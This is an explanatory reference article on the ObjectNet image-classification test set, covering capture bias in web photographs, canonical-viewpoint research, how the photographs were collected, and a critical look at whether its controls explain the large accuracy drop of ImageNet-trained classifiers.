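# ObjectNet and test photographs of objects in unusual rotations, viewpoints and settings

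## How web photographs show objects, and why that matters for testing

ObjectNet is a set of 50,000 photographs of household objects for testing image classifiers, the computer programs that name what a picture shows. Researchers at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab released it in 2019. Most test sets of this kind consist of pictures that somebody had already put on the web. The ObjectNet pictures are new: paid workers took them at home, following randomly drawn instructions about how to turn the object, which room to put it in and where to hold the camera. Classifiers that did well on web photographs did much worse on these. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, reported a drop of 40 to 45 percentage points against ImageNet, the standard collection of web photographs. (A percentage point is the plain difference between two percentages, so a fall from 80% to 40% is a fall of 40 points.)

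Researchers still disagree about why accuracy fell so far. Barbu and colleagues' explanation is that people photograph objects in a narrow range of ways, that classifiers trained on those photographs come to depend on this regularity, and that ObjectNet removes it. The first claim is mainly about human behavior, and psychologists had been collecting evidence on it for almost forty years before ObjectNet appeared.

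### Classifiers, ImageNet and accuracy

An image classifier gives a photograph a score for every label on a fixed list, and the label with the highest score is its answer. Engineers train the classifier on a large set of labelled photographs, called the training set, by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Then they test it on photographs not used in training.

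For most of the 2010s, both training and test photographs came from ImageNet. The full database holds more than 14 million pictures in almost 22,000 classes. Its makers collected the pictures by entering the names of things into image search engines, and employed over 49,000 workers from 167 countries, according to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). "ImageNet" usually means a smaller part of this database, with 1,000 classes, 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. An annual competition used this part and drew more than fifty institutions, according to its organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The competition had a separate test set with hidden labels, but most published accuracy figures refer to the validation images.

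Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose label is the model's first guess, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose label is among its first five. If the picture shows a chair and the model's best guesses are stool, table, chair, desk and bench, in that order, the answer is wrong under top-1 but right under top-5. Papers often report error instead, which is 100% minus accuracy. The competition's main criterion was top-5 error, according to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). The winning entry's top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which lists these figures, puts a trained human's error at about 5% on the same task.

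However, the 2.25% error measures performance only on pictures like ImageNet's. When the images a model is used or tested on differ systematically from its training images, researchers call this a distribution shift. ImageNet itself contains a mild one, since its training images came from several search engines and its validation images almost entirely from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Both sources still consist of pictures that somebody thought worth putting online.

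### A chair for sharing and a chair in the way

Suppose a man wants to show friends a chair he has just restored. He stands it upright on a clear bit of floor, turns it a little so that the front, one side and the seat all show, and steps back until it all fits in the frame, with the chair in the middle. If he takes a second photograph, it will look much like the first, and he won't upload one of the underside.

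A household robot may have to find its way around the same chair. If its camera is a few inches above the floor, it will see mostly the chair's four legs and the bottom of the seat. The chair may be halfway under a table with a coat over it. It may be lying on its side because a child knocked it over, or standing upside down on the table because somebody is mopping. The robot has to recognize the chair in all of these cases to avoid bumping into it.

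The robot's view differs from the photograph in pose, viewpoint and background. Pose, or rotation, is how the object itself is turned, so the toppled chair has a new pose. Viewpoint is the direction from which the camera sees the object and its setting, so the robot on the floor has a different viewpoint on a chair that nobody has moved. Background is everything else in the picture, such as the kitchen tiles or the tabletop. If an object were floating in empty space, pose and viewpoint would be hard to tell apart, because tipping a chair backwards and lowering the camera can produce the same outline. In a real room, the floor shows the difference, because it tilts in the picture when the camera tilts but stays level when the chair topples.

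An in-plane rotation turns the picture like a clock hand without changing which surfaces are visible, while an out-of-plane rotation turns the object in depth, hiding some surfaces and revealing others. Chairs seen from below are difficult to recognize mostly because of out-of-plane rotation, which hides the backrest.

The restorer's habits, shared by millions of people, produce what vision researchers call capture bias, meaning regularities in a photo collection that come from how people place, frame and photograph things. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) distinguishes it from selection bias, which comes from the compilers' preference for certain kinds of picture, such as street scenes. Barbu and colleagues attribute capture bias to the purpose of the photographs. People upload pictures that they want others to see, which makes odd rotations, unusual backgrounds,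 partly hidden objects and bad light less likely.

Framing is also part of capture bias. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), a study of how well current models recognise objects away from the middle of an image, calls the habit of placing the object of interest near the centre "photographer bias". People also share ideas about how much of the frame an object should fill. In *Canonical Visual Size for Real-World Objects*, Konkle and Oliva (2011) asked 64 people to draw sixteen named objects, one to a page, on small, medium or large paper. People drew larger on larger paper, keeping the ratio of drawing to page about the same. Within each paper size, they drew objects that are small in real life smaller than those that are large. These were drawings, not photographs, but they suggest that people already have a sense of how large a chair should be in a picture before they photograph one.

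### Canonical viewpoints

The restorer photographed his chair from what psychologists call the canonical viewpoint, the view of an object that people prefer, photograph most often and recognise fastest. The idea goes back to experiments that Palmer, Rosch and Chase published in 1981. *What object attributes determine canonical views?* (Blanz, Tarr and colleagues, 1996) gives a full account of them.

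Palmer and his colleagues ran four experiments with a small set of familiar objects. In one, people rated twelve photographs of each object, taken from the front, back, side and top and from angles in between. In another, people heard an object's name, formed a mental image and reported how much of each surface they could see in it. In a third, people photographed each object from the view they liked best. In all three, people favoured off-axis views, such as the three-quarter view in which the front, a side and the top are all visible. The horse was a slight exception. A side view turned slightly off the axis averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), and a view from above came last at 6.36, according to ratings reproduced in Mezuman and Weiss's *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*. Konkle and Oliva note that clocks were another exception, since people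 ranked the plain front view highest.

In the fourth experiment, people named the objects aloud from the best view, the worst view and two views in between, and the better the view, the faster they answered. Lawson and Humphreys, in *View-specific effects of depth rotation and foreshortening*, confirmed that people have more trouble naming foreshortened views, in which the length of the object points towards the viewer and looks squashed. But once people had named a foreshortened view of an object, they named the next foreshortened view of it at least as fast as a more typical one. So bad views are hard partly because they are unfamiliar, and seeing one once removed much of the difficulty. Liter and Bülthoff (1997), in *View canonicality affects naming but not name verification of common objects*, found that the view matters when people have to come up with the name, but not when they only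 have to check a name against the picture. A classifier choosing among 1,000 labels is doing something closer to naming.

The 1981 experiments gave people a small, fixed set of photographs. Blanz and colleagues instead let people turn computer models of objects in any direction on a screen, and recorded the exact angle at which each person stopped. The researchers asked them to imagine making a brochure and choose the view that would give customers the best impression. A group of 36 people did this with one set of objects and a group of 28 with another. Three of the objects were chairs, so this experiment comes close to testing the restorer example directly.

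In the study by Blanz and colleagues, people mostly chose to view chairs from an angle. Of 105 tabulated choices of view, 92 showed the chair turned more than 10 degrees left or right of its plane of symmetry, and the other 13 were roughly straight on. For chairs, cars and a cow, the off-axis choices clustered 35 to 42 degrees from the front and only 8 to 15 degrees above the horizontal. People also kept the chair close to upright, with 85% of their settings within 5 degrees of vertical on the screen and 99% within 20. The low camera height is the least certain of these findings, because the display drew the chair as if from 4.3 metres away, and Blanz and colleagues thought this might have influenced the choice.

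They then gave 45 people the mental-image task, and the results contradict those of 1981. People matching a model to the chair they imagined chose straight views far more often than people making a brochure had. With two chair models, 26 of 88 choices were within 10 degrees of the plane of symmetry. For an aeroplane, the two tasks produced nearly opposite answers. People making a brochure avoided the level view, in which the wings shrink to a line, while people working from a mental image preferred it. So probably no single canonical viewpoint holds for every task. This does little to weaken the case for capture bias, since photographs on the web come from people doing something very like the brochure task.

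In 2012, Mezuman and Weiss tested whether photographs on the web show objects from the views chosen in the laboratory. They took twelve categories from the Palmer experiments (Blanz and colleagues count fifteen objects), entered each name into Google's image search and sorted the top results by hand into piles of similar views. They used 400 pictures each for the car, the horse, the shoe and the steam iron, and 100 each for the other eight. In 11 of the 12 categories, the biggest pile showed the canonical view from the laboratory or its mirror image. The exception was the horse, whose most common web view had come second in the ratings.

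Sorting pictures by hand is impractical for large collections, so Mezuman and Weiss wrote a program that finds the densest cluster of similar-looking pictures in a category, and a person then checks that the cluster shows one view. The program agreed with the hand count in ten of the original twelve categories. They ran it on ImageNet pictures of 54 everyday categories and 552 kinds of mammal, and in most of these the checker confirmed a dominant view. The workers who cleaned up ImageNet were asked only to verify that the object was present, so the preference must have come in earlier, from the people who took the photographs and put them online or from the search engines that ranked them.

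Two of Mezuman and Weiss's findings matter for testing. First, the favoured view depends on the kind of object. The most common view was off-axis for about 20% of the categories, and a plain side view or a frontal view, often just the animal's face, for more than 60%. If chairs usually appear at three-quarters, clocks from the front and horses from the side, then the angle alone is a clue to what the object is. Second, web photographs poorly represent what people see from day to day. People mostly look down at dogs, yet many of the most common photographs show a dog from its own height. People see tools in use, but the typical photograph of a tool isn't the user's view. The researchers relied on common sense for what people usually see and didn't measure it, but their examples are convincing. A model trained on web photographs has learned from the views people choose to show each other, but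 a robot in a house will see objects from everyday views.

### Telling collections apart

A different line of work is often cited as evidence for capture bias. If every large photo collection were a fair sample of the same visual world, nobody could tell which collection a given picture came from. Torralba and Efros tested this with a task they called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve collections, including ImageNet, to identify each image's source instead of the object in it. They then tested it on 300 new images per collection, repeating the test 20 times. The best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

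Some of that is unsurprising, because the compilers had different aims. One of the twelve collections consisted of objects photographed in a laboratory, and others focused on whole scenes rather than single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars, cropped to the bounding boxes (rectangles drawn round each car) that came with five of the collections. The classifier still identified the right source 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Among the cars whose source was easiest to identify, they saw mostly side views from Caltech-101 and non-canonical viewpoints from PASCAL. They also saw many racing cars from ImageNet, and cars from LabelMe that were often partly blocked by small objects. They noticed these differences by eye, and nobody measured how much of the 61% came from viewpoint. Viewpoint may have contributed little, since a racing car is easy to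 recognise from any side.

The differences between collections hurt programs' performance. Torralba and Efros trained programs to pick out pictures containing cars and scored them by average precision, which rises towards 100 as a program finds more of the cars with fewer false alarms. Programs averaged 53.4 on the collection that had supplied their training images and 27.5 on the others. Capture bias was only one of the four causes they suspected, along with how pictures were selected, disagreement about labels, and which pictures each collection used as examples of "not a car".

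Thirteen years later Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, played the game again with much larger collections and modern neural networks. Their main trio was YFCC, which consists of Flickr photographs, and CC and DataComp, which both consist of captioned images from across the web. With a million training images from each, a network named the source of unseen pictures correctly 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. They also tried every possible trio from a pool of six collections, twenty in all. The network passed 62% on each and 80% on sixteen. (One can't set 84.7% beside the 39% of 2011 and call it a doubling, because a choice among three is easier than a choice among twelve.)

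Liu and He tried to rule out less interesting explanations. One was that the network had memorised its training pictures. To test this, they divided a single collection at random into three and trained a network to tell the parts apart. It got about 33% of new images right, which is chance. Another was that each collection carried an invisible technical trace, such as its own level of file compression. They blurred the images, added noise and shrank them, and even at 32 by 32 pixels accuracy was 68.4%. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning did much worse than the network, averaging 45.4%, although they could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked.

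Liu and He wrote that the concrete forms of the bias the networks were picking up "remain largely unclear". The volunteers mentioned people and scenery as signs of YFCC, and white backgrounds and single products as signs of DataComp. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) examined the same three collections and came to a similar view. YFCC leans heavily towards outdoor scenes and people doing things together, DataComp has the fewest distinct objects per image, and both CC and DataComp contain many advertisements, infographics and other digital graphics. These are all differences in what the pictures show rather than in how an object is turned.

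So the game shows that collections are distinguishable, but it is weak evidence about pose. It also can't detect a habit that all the collections share, because a network can only use what differs between them. If every collection shows its chairs upright and at a three-quarter angle, that habit doesn't help identify the source, and accuracy could fall to chance however strong the habit is. Torralba and Efros raised this possibility when they remarked that capture bias might be similar across datasets. The view counts of Mezuman and Weiss are better evidence that the habit exists. Testing whether classifiers depend on it requires photographs that deliberately show objects in other poses.

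### The logic of a control

Barbu and colleagues borrowed their method from the experimental sciences, where researchers design controls to remove confounds. They use "confound" to mean an accidental link between the right answer and some other feature of the input, which lets a subject answer correctly for the wrong reason. Vision researchers had mostly relied on collecting more pictures, but new pictures reflect the same habits if the same kind of photographer takes them.

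Suppose a test that doesn't control for rotation has 100 photographs of chairs and 100 of baseball bats. The chair is standing up in 90 of the chair pictures, and the bat is lying down in 90 of the bat pictures. A program that can only distinguish standing objects from lying ones could label everything standing "chair" and everything lying down "bat". It would get 180 of the 200 pictures right, a score of 90%, but it would mislabel every chair that had been tipped over.

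Suppose the photographers now toss a coin before each picture to decide whether the object stands or lies. About half of the chairs stand, and so do about half of the bats, so the same program with the same rule scores about 50%, the same as guessing. In the notation of probability, P(class | pose) now equals P(class), which means that knowing how the object is turned doesn't change the odds on what it is. The same reasoning applies to rooms and camera positions. If the photographers choose the room at random, a tiled wall no longer makes a toothbrush more likely. A program that does well on such a test must be using something other than the pose or the room, and the obvious candidate is the object's shape.

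ObjectNet applies this to rotation, viewpoint and background together, though in practice the independence is approximate. Some objects are harder to prop up at strange angles than others, and Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that poses in the finished photographs are still somewhat correlated with class. Workers also held some kinds of object in their hands more often than others, so a visible hand remains a small clue to the class.

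Drawing poses at random breaks the link between pose and class. Because ObjectNet spreads its objects over the whole range of rotations, it also includes many views that are rare on the web. These effects are separate, since photographing every chair, bat and clock upright from the same three-quarter angle would break the link without adding any unusual poses. When accuracy falls on ObjectNet, the model may have relied on pose as a clue to class. It may also have seen few such views in training, which is a different weakness with different remedies. Some views may simply hide the parts that make an object recognisable, in which case people should struggle with them too. Barbu and colleagues say that a small percentage of their viewpoints and rotations are difficult for humans.

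## ObjectNet: how the photographs were made and what the first tests found

Tossing a coin to decide whether a chair stands or lies is easy in a thought experiment. With real objects in real homes, somebody has to explain to strangers which way to turn a French press, without showing them a picture that would influence which French press they choose. Solving problems like this took Barbu and colleagues longer than collecting the photographs. They spent three years on the design and the phone app and one more year gathering pictures, according to MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world’s best computer vision models*. (ObjectNet3D, an older database that matches objects in web photographs to 3D models, is unrelated.)

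### One photograph, from assignment to test set

The photographers were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs. Each worker saw ten kinds of household object and picked one they had at home, or asked for another ten. The app offered rarer objects more often, because workers would otherwise have photographed mostly common ones.

The app runs on the photographer's phone and describes the object to photograph in one to four words. It doesn't show a picture of the object, because the photographer might then look for one like it. The exceptions were forks and spoons, for which Barbu and colleagues supplied rough sketches because people couldn't agree on how to label the sides of a fork.

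To explain the pose without a picture, the app shows a rectangular box with two labelled faces, which for a chair are the front and the top. The box starts with its front towards the worker and its top upward, then turns to the assigned rotation. If the chair has to lie on its back, the face marked "front" ends up pointing at the ceiling. A second animation shows the worker where to hold the camera. An object that looks the same all the way round has only one labelled direction, and a ball has none. In about a third of the trials, workers also saw a 3D car turned the same way, as a hint.

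She takes the chair to the assigned room, say the kitchen, and lays it on its back. The phone draws the box over the live camera picture, with arrows marking the front and top, and she lines the chair up with the box. She then takes the picture and confirms that it shows the right kind of object and isn't too blurry. The researchers found the overlay essential because workers couldn't reliably remember the rotation. The app gave no advice on keeping an object in position, so some workers propped objects up and others held them. The job took about a minute and a half per object and paid about $10 an hour, or 25 cents a photograph.

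The app chose the room, the camera position and the object's rotation at random. There were four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom and bathroom), three camera positions (from the top, from the side and at 45 degrees) and 50 rotations. The researchers chose the rotations by spreading points evenly over a sphere, then moving points near the equator or a pole exactly onto it. This gives 600 combinations, but ObjectNet has only about 160 photographs per class, so most combinations never occur for a given class. Researchers can compare chairs in kitchens with chairs in bedrooms, but there may be no photograph of a chair lying on its back in a bathroom, seen from above.

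Workers posed objects to within about 20 degrees of the target rotation, depending on the axis. Fifty points spread evenly over a sphere are roughly 30 degrees from their nearest neighbours, so a 20-degree error can leave an object closer to another assigned rotation than to its own. The rotation labels are therefore precise enough to tell a toppled chair from a standing one, but too coarse for plotting accuracy against angle.

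ObjectNet also controls backgrounds only loosely. Barbu and colleagues told workers which room to use, but not where in the room to put the object or how much clutter to leave around it, so a mug on a bare kitchen counter and a mug among the washing-up count as having the same background.

### What the researchers threw out

Barbu and colleagues began with a list of 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 as unsuitable, giving five reasons. Sixteen were hard to move, like beds, and eight raised safety concerns, like fire alarms. Ten confused the workers, who disagreed, for example, about what an armband is. Five raised privacy concerns, and two were living things. These numbers add up to 41, not 55. The researchers explain the mismatch by saying some classes were unsuitable for more than one reason, but that would make the total too high, so the list is probably incomplete. They dropped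 another 52 classes, such as golf clubs, because too few workers owned one, which left 313.

The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, about 16 each. The researchers checked every one by hand and kept 50,000, as many as in ImageNet's validation set. The most common problem, in 23% of the photographs, was that a worker who didn't have the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. The researchers removed these because models recognise them very easily. Another 20% came from central locations where many workers do such jobs together, so that the same few rooms would have appeared behind a great many objects. In 10% the object was in the wrong kind of room, or the picture showed a face or other private information. (Some pictures had more than one problem, which is why the shares add up to more than the 48% removed.)

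Some workers spoiled their photographs by trying to make them look better. MIT News reports that they stuck labels on the objects or staged them on white backgrounds, for example. This reintroduced the capture bias that the researchers were paying them to avoid.

The checkers had instructions to reject a picture only if it clearly broke the rules. If they had rejected everything they couldn't recognise, the set would have kept only objects that are easy for people, and the comparison between people and models would have been unfair. Lenient checking can let wrong pictures through, but Barbu and colleagues argue that this is rare, because workers either did the job almost perfectly or got nearly every picture wrong, so a puzzling photograph from a reliable worker probably does show the right object. Their argument is reasonable, but Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, went through thousands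 of the photographs and found some with wrong labels, including a pillow, a skirt and a tray, and many in which a hand covers part of the object.

### A test set without a training set

Barbu and colleagues released only a test set, because training and test pictures collected together share subtle patterns that people don't notice but large networks can exploit. A model's score then partly reflects how well it has learned those patterns.

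The licence also forbids using the photographs to tune the parameters of any model, and it requires anyone who posts one on the web to keep the one-pixel red border around it. These two clauses are added to a standard Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use. The border is there because engineers now gather training pictures from the web by the million, and test pictures can end up among them. A well-known set of bird photographs, for example, had already turned out to share pictures with ImageNet. Anyone who finds a picture with a red border in a training set can tell that it belongs to a test, and can find out which one with a reverse image search.

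The border only works if the people assembling training sets look for it. Testers also have to remove it before showing a picture to a model. Hugging Face's *ObjectNet (720P Shortest Edge)*, a repackaged copy of the photographs, notes that the border in the original files is two pixels wide, although their description says one. A tester who follows the description and trims one pixel leaves a thin red frame around every picture.

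### The first scores

Barbu and colleagues tested six neural networks, chosen as top performers of their years: AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016), Inception-v4 (2017), and NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L (both 2018). All six were trained on ImageNet and could only give its labels, so the researchers used only the overlap classes, the 113 ObjectNet classes they could match to ImageNet classes. According to Borji's *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), these classes contain 18,574 photographs.

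Accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet pictures of the same 113 classes, and the drop was about the same for top-1 and top-5. These classes are slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, but using the same classes in both tests keeps that from contributing to the drop. ResNet-152 had a top-1 accuracy of 29% on ObjectNet, so its accuracy on the matching ImageNet classes must have been around 70%.

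Other accounts give different figures for what seems to be the same result. MIT News reports a fall from a high of 97% to between 50% and 55%. These are presumably top-5 scores of the best networks, since no network of the time came near 97% on top-1. *Understanding object recognition performance at scale in machines and humans* (Mayo, 2019), a master's thesis by one of ObjectNet's authors, reports a fall from 71% to 25%. The drop is similar in each case. Barbu and colleagues said in a question-and-answer post that it surprised them, because they had expected the networks to do worse than people but not by so much.

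The drop was also about the same for old and new networks. In a reply to the conference reviewers, which NeurIPS published with the paper, the researchers wrote that each point gained on ImageNet had brought about one point on ObjectNet. They read this as bad news, since the gap wasn't closing. But it also means that six years of progress on ImageNet hadn't consisted only of learning ImageNet's habits. If it had, the scores on ObjectNet would have stayed flat. (The gap did shrink later, with models trained on far more pictures.)

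Accuracy varied widely between classes. ResNet-152 recognised 60% to 80% of the plungers, safety pins and drills, but fewer than 5% of the French presses, pitchers and plates. Borji examined why safety pins were so easy to recognise and found that the photographs usually show a single pin in somebody's hand, probably at about the same distance from the camera each time. The workers still shared habits in how they photographed an object even though the rotations were drawn at random, but this doesn't prove that those habits helped the networks.

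People did far better. Seven annotators scored around 95%, and the pictures they consistently got wrong showed either unusual examples of an object or views that hid nearly everything useful. But Barbu and colleagues called this result preliminary, and the annotators had a different task from the networks. As Borji points out, they listed the objects in the scene in their own words, while a network had to produce the one label that the researchers had assigned. If a photograph of a mug also contains a lamp and a keyboard, a person can list all three and presumably get credit for the mug, but a network whose best guess is "keyboard" is wrong on top-1. People were surely better than these networks, but comparing 95% with 29% exaggerates the difference. Later experiments, in which people saw the pictures only briefly, measured human performance more carefully.

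### Do the controls explain the drop?

Barbu and colleagues state in their abstract that the drop is "due to the controls for biases". The overall drop alone doesn't show this, because ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in many ways besides pose, viewpoint and room. The pictures were taken with phones, often held by hand in poor indoor light. Many were taken outside the United States, where, according to MIT News, ripe oranges may be green and bananas come in different sizes. The pictures also often include objects other than the target, and Borji later found that showing the networks only the target raised their scores considerably.

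The main evidence for the causal claim comes from comparing photographs within ObjectNet. Every photograph has a record of its room, camera position and assigned rotation, so the researchers could compare ResNet-152's accuracy across these conditions. They report gaps between the best and worst conditions of about 15 points for backgrounds, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. They write that accuracy would have been fairly uniform if these conditions did not affect the network.

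Reviewer 2 was impressed by this analysis, writing in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019) that it ruled out some other variable, such as lighting, as the main cause of the drop.

The gaps depend, however, on how the researchers calculated them. For each object class, they ranked the rooms from highest to lowest accuracy. They then averaged the accuracies of the top-ranked rooms across all classes, did the same for the second-ranked rooms, and so on. Averaging by room instead would hide some effects, since the best room may be the kitchen for plates and the bathroom for toothbrushes. But ranking produces a gap between the first and last rooms even when the differences are due to chance.

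If the network gets 48 of a class's 164 photographs right, or 29%, and viewpoint makes no difference to that class, we would expect 16 correct answers from each of three viewpoints with about 55 photographs each. But by luck the network might well get 19 right from the side, 16 at 45 degrees and 13 from the top, or 35%, 29% and 24%. The 11-point gap between the side and the top would be due to chance alone. In the next class, the lucky viewpoint might be the top. Averaging over many classes would normally cancel out such accidents, but it can't here because the ranking always puts each class's luckiest viewpoint first and its unluckiest last.

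How large a gap should one expect from luck alone? The answer below is this reference's own calculation and not a published result. If a network has probability *p* of being right on each of *n* photographs, its measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.29 and *n* = 164/3, the standard deviation is 6.1 points. The highest and lowest of three independent draws from a bell curve are expected to be 1.69 standard deviations apart, so the expected gap is 10.4 points. For four rooms, *n* is 164/4 and the standard deviation is 7.1 points. The expected distance for four draws is 2.06 standard deviations, or 14.6 points.

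This assumes that the photographs divide evenly, that every class has the same size and accuracy, and that each answer is independent of the others. Classes plainly differ in both size and accuracy. Chance produces smaller swings when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, so classes like French presses contribute less noise. If half the classes had an accuracy of 9% and the other half 49%, which still averages 29%, the expected gaps would fall to about 9 and 13 points. But class sizes range from 55 to 284 photographs, according to Borji, and uneven sizes increase the gap slightly. The gap would also increase if answers for photographs by the same worker tended to be right or wrong together.

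| Control | Settings | Photographs per setting in an average class | Reported gap | Gap expected from luck, all classes at 29% | Gap expected from luck, half at 9% and half at 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 3 | 55 | 15 points | 10 points | 9 points |
| Background | 4 | 41 | 15 points | 15 points | 13 points |

The background gap is therefore about what we would expect if the room didn't matter. The viewpoint gap is about 5 points larger than we would expect from luck alone, and luck would rarely move an average over 113 classes more than a point or so from its expected value.

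If the real effects of viewpoint also follow a bell curve, a real gap of about 11 points, combined with the 10 points from noise, would produce the 15 reported. The real gap isn't simply 15 minus 10, because real and random differences partly cancel and partly reinforce each other, so their squares roughly add. The same calculation for background gives 3 to 8 points, depending on how much the classes differ. These estimates are fragile because Barbu and colleagues seem to have rounded their gaps to the nearest five. If the background gap was 13 or 17, the estimate for background would change a great deal.

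The 20-point rotation gap is harder to assess, because neither the researchers' text nor their chart's caption gives the number of groups into which they sorted the rotations. They must have combined rotations into broader groups or compared something other than the best and worst. An average class has only about three photographs per rotation, so if they had ranked all 50 rotations separately, luck alone would have put the best at around 90% and the worst at zero. With five or six equal groups, luck alone would produce a 20-point gap.

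The researchers themselves mention a second problem with rotation. After they removed the bad photographs, some classes had no pictures left for some rotations, so the groups at the low end of the ranking contain few images per class. A class with missing rotations may contribute to the top of the ranking but not to the bottom. The two ends would then average over partly different classes, so some of the gap between them could come from the classes rather than the rotations.

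Rotation probably matters, since people struggle with foreshortened views, but we can't determine how much from the published gaps.

### Picking the good conditions

Barbu and colleagues make the stronger claim that if one keeps only the better-performing conditions in the same data, accuracy mostly returns to the level seen on ImageNet. They don't give a figure or say which conditions they kept. In their reply to the reviewers, published by NeurIPS, they go further and say that they chose a subset of ObjectNet with the same biases as ImageNet, and that accuracy on it reached that of humans.

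These two claims differ, because human accuracy was around 95%, while ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet pictures of these classes was around 70%. Perhaps the reply refers to top-5 scores, or to a better network.

The difference in how they describe the selection matters more. Choosing photographs because they resemble ImageNet's is a fair test of the causal claim, but choosing conditions because the network did well on them is not, if its accuracy is then reported on the same photographs. If we again assume that room, viewpoint and rotation have no effect on accuracy, we can choose the best of the twelve combinations of room and viewpoint for each class, with about 14 photographs in each combination. By the same arithmetic, the best combination will have an accuracy of around 49% by chance, up from 29%. If we also choose among 50 rotations, most combinations contain one photograph or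 none, and a class can reach 100% as long as the network recognised a single picture in it.

The reported gaps don't suggest a full recovery either. If conditions are spread evenly around the average, moving from the average to the best condition gains half the gap between best and worst, which is 7.5 points for background, 10 for rotation and 7.5 for viewpoint. If these gains simply add up, they total 25 points, including any part due to luck, while the drop was 40 to 45 points. The three controls might reinforce each other, so that a good rotation helps more when the viewpoint is also good, but the researchers would have to show this on photographs they hadn't used to choose the conditions.

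Checking this requires no new photographs, because Barbu and colleagues released the annotations for each image along with the pictures. Anyone can shuffle the viewpoint labels at random within each class, rank the viewpoints again and measure the gap. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of gaps that chance produces with the real class sizes and accuracies, without any of the assumptions made above. Another way is to rank the viewpoints on one half of the photographs and measure the gap on the other half, where a viewpoint that ranked high only by chance is no more likely than any other to do well.

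To test the larger claim, one would choose photographs by pose, without looking at the scores. For instance, one could keep only objects photographed at 45 degrees in the five assigned rotations closest to their usual upright position. If the assignments were evenly spread, this would leave about 620 of the 18,574 photographs, enough to measure accuracy to within 4 percentage points. If accuracy on these were close to 70%, the controls would explain most of the drop, but if it were still near 35%, other factors would explain most of it.

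An even better test would require new photographs, because ObjectNet has no comparison group like the one in a drug trial. The same workers could have photographed the same objects twice, once as instructed and once however they liked. The phones, rooms, objects and lighting would then have been the same in both sets, so any difference in accuracy would have come from how the workers took the photographs.

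### Retraining the last layer

Barbu and colleagues' other argument for the causal claim required a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet. A network like ResNet-152 passes a picture through many layers of computation, and the last layer turns the results into a score for each label. The researchers took a network already trained on ImageNet, retrained only this last layer on a few ObjectNet photographs of each class, and tested it on other ObjectNet photographs.

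| ObjectNet photographs per class used in training | Top-1 accuracy, overlap classes only | Top-1 accuracy, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

They considered these improvements small. Citing a survey by Simon Kornblith and colleagues, they write that training on eight images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on eleven other datasets, compared with 10 on ObjectNet. They concluded that ObjectNet is difficult because of its controls and not because of the particulars of its pictures. In their reply, published by NeurIPS, they estimated that each doubling of the training photographs added about 2 points and argued that more data alone won't fix the problem. At that rate, raising accuracy from 50% to 70% would take ten more doublings, or some 65,000 photographs of each class.

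The comparison with other datasets isn't quite fair. On those, the network seems to have already trained on one image of each class at the start, and most of its 37-point gain came from learning what the new classes were. ResNet-152 had already learned ObjectNet's overlap classes from ImageNet, so it had less to gain on them. With all 313 classes, most of them new to the network, eight photographs per class were enough to reach 23%, compared with 0.3% for guessing. MIT News wrote that the models "improved only slightly" after training on half of ObjectNet, which understates a rise from 29% to 50%.

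The gains do slow down quickly, and ObjectNet does seem harder to learn than most collections, but this doesn't show that the controls are the reason. Eight photographs of a chair can include at most eight of the 50 rotations, so the pose explanation predicts slow progress. But they also include at most eight living rooms, eight kinds of clutter and eight designs of chair, and anything that makes the photographs of a class differ from one another will slow learning. Because the researchers retrained only the last layer, the experiment also doesn't show what would happen if a whole network learned from photographs like these. It shows that the features ResNet-152 had learned from ImageNet don't separate the classes well in ObjectNet's pictures, whatever the cause.

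### Limits, and what a score on ObjectNet means

Barbu and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. All the objects are indoor things that many people own and can pick up, so there are no trees, buses or animals. The objects also can't be very large, very small, dangerous or attached to a wall, and the researchers couldn't ask people to damage their belongings. Workers could turn a sweater as instructed, but nobody controlled how it folded. The labelled box also favours certain designs, since workers can only point the front of a chair at the ceiling if the chair has a recognisable front.

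Pose still correlates with class, and some classes tend to have particular colours or materials. Reviewer 1 for NeurIPS also counted the hands holding some of the objects as a bias created by the method itself. In their published reply, the researchers agreed but argued that such biases can't help a network much, because even training on ObjectNet improved accuracy so little. They also thought removing more biases would have lowered the scores further.

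Reviewer 1 also objected that ObjectNet doesn't control for occlusion or clutter. Most of its objects are near the middle of the picture with little or nothing in front of them, which makes the test easier in that respect. The researchers said they would add occlusion in a later version. Dan Gutfreund, one of the researchers, said in TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) that partly hiding objects in a systematic way is very difficult and would take more time to work out.

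One disagreement was about whether these biases should be removed at all. All three reviewers pointed out that regularities in photographs can reflect regularities in the world. Plates are more common in kitchens than in bathrooms, and chairs stand upright most of the time, so a program that uses these patterns will usually be right. In the reply published by NeurIPS, the researchers accepted that such regularities improve performance on average, but said that relying on them is dangerous. A robot or a self-driving car most needs to be reliable in unusual situations, which are also the ones its developers are least likely to have tried.

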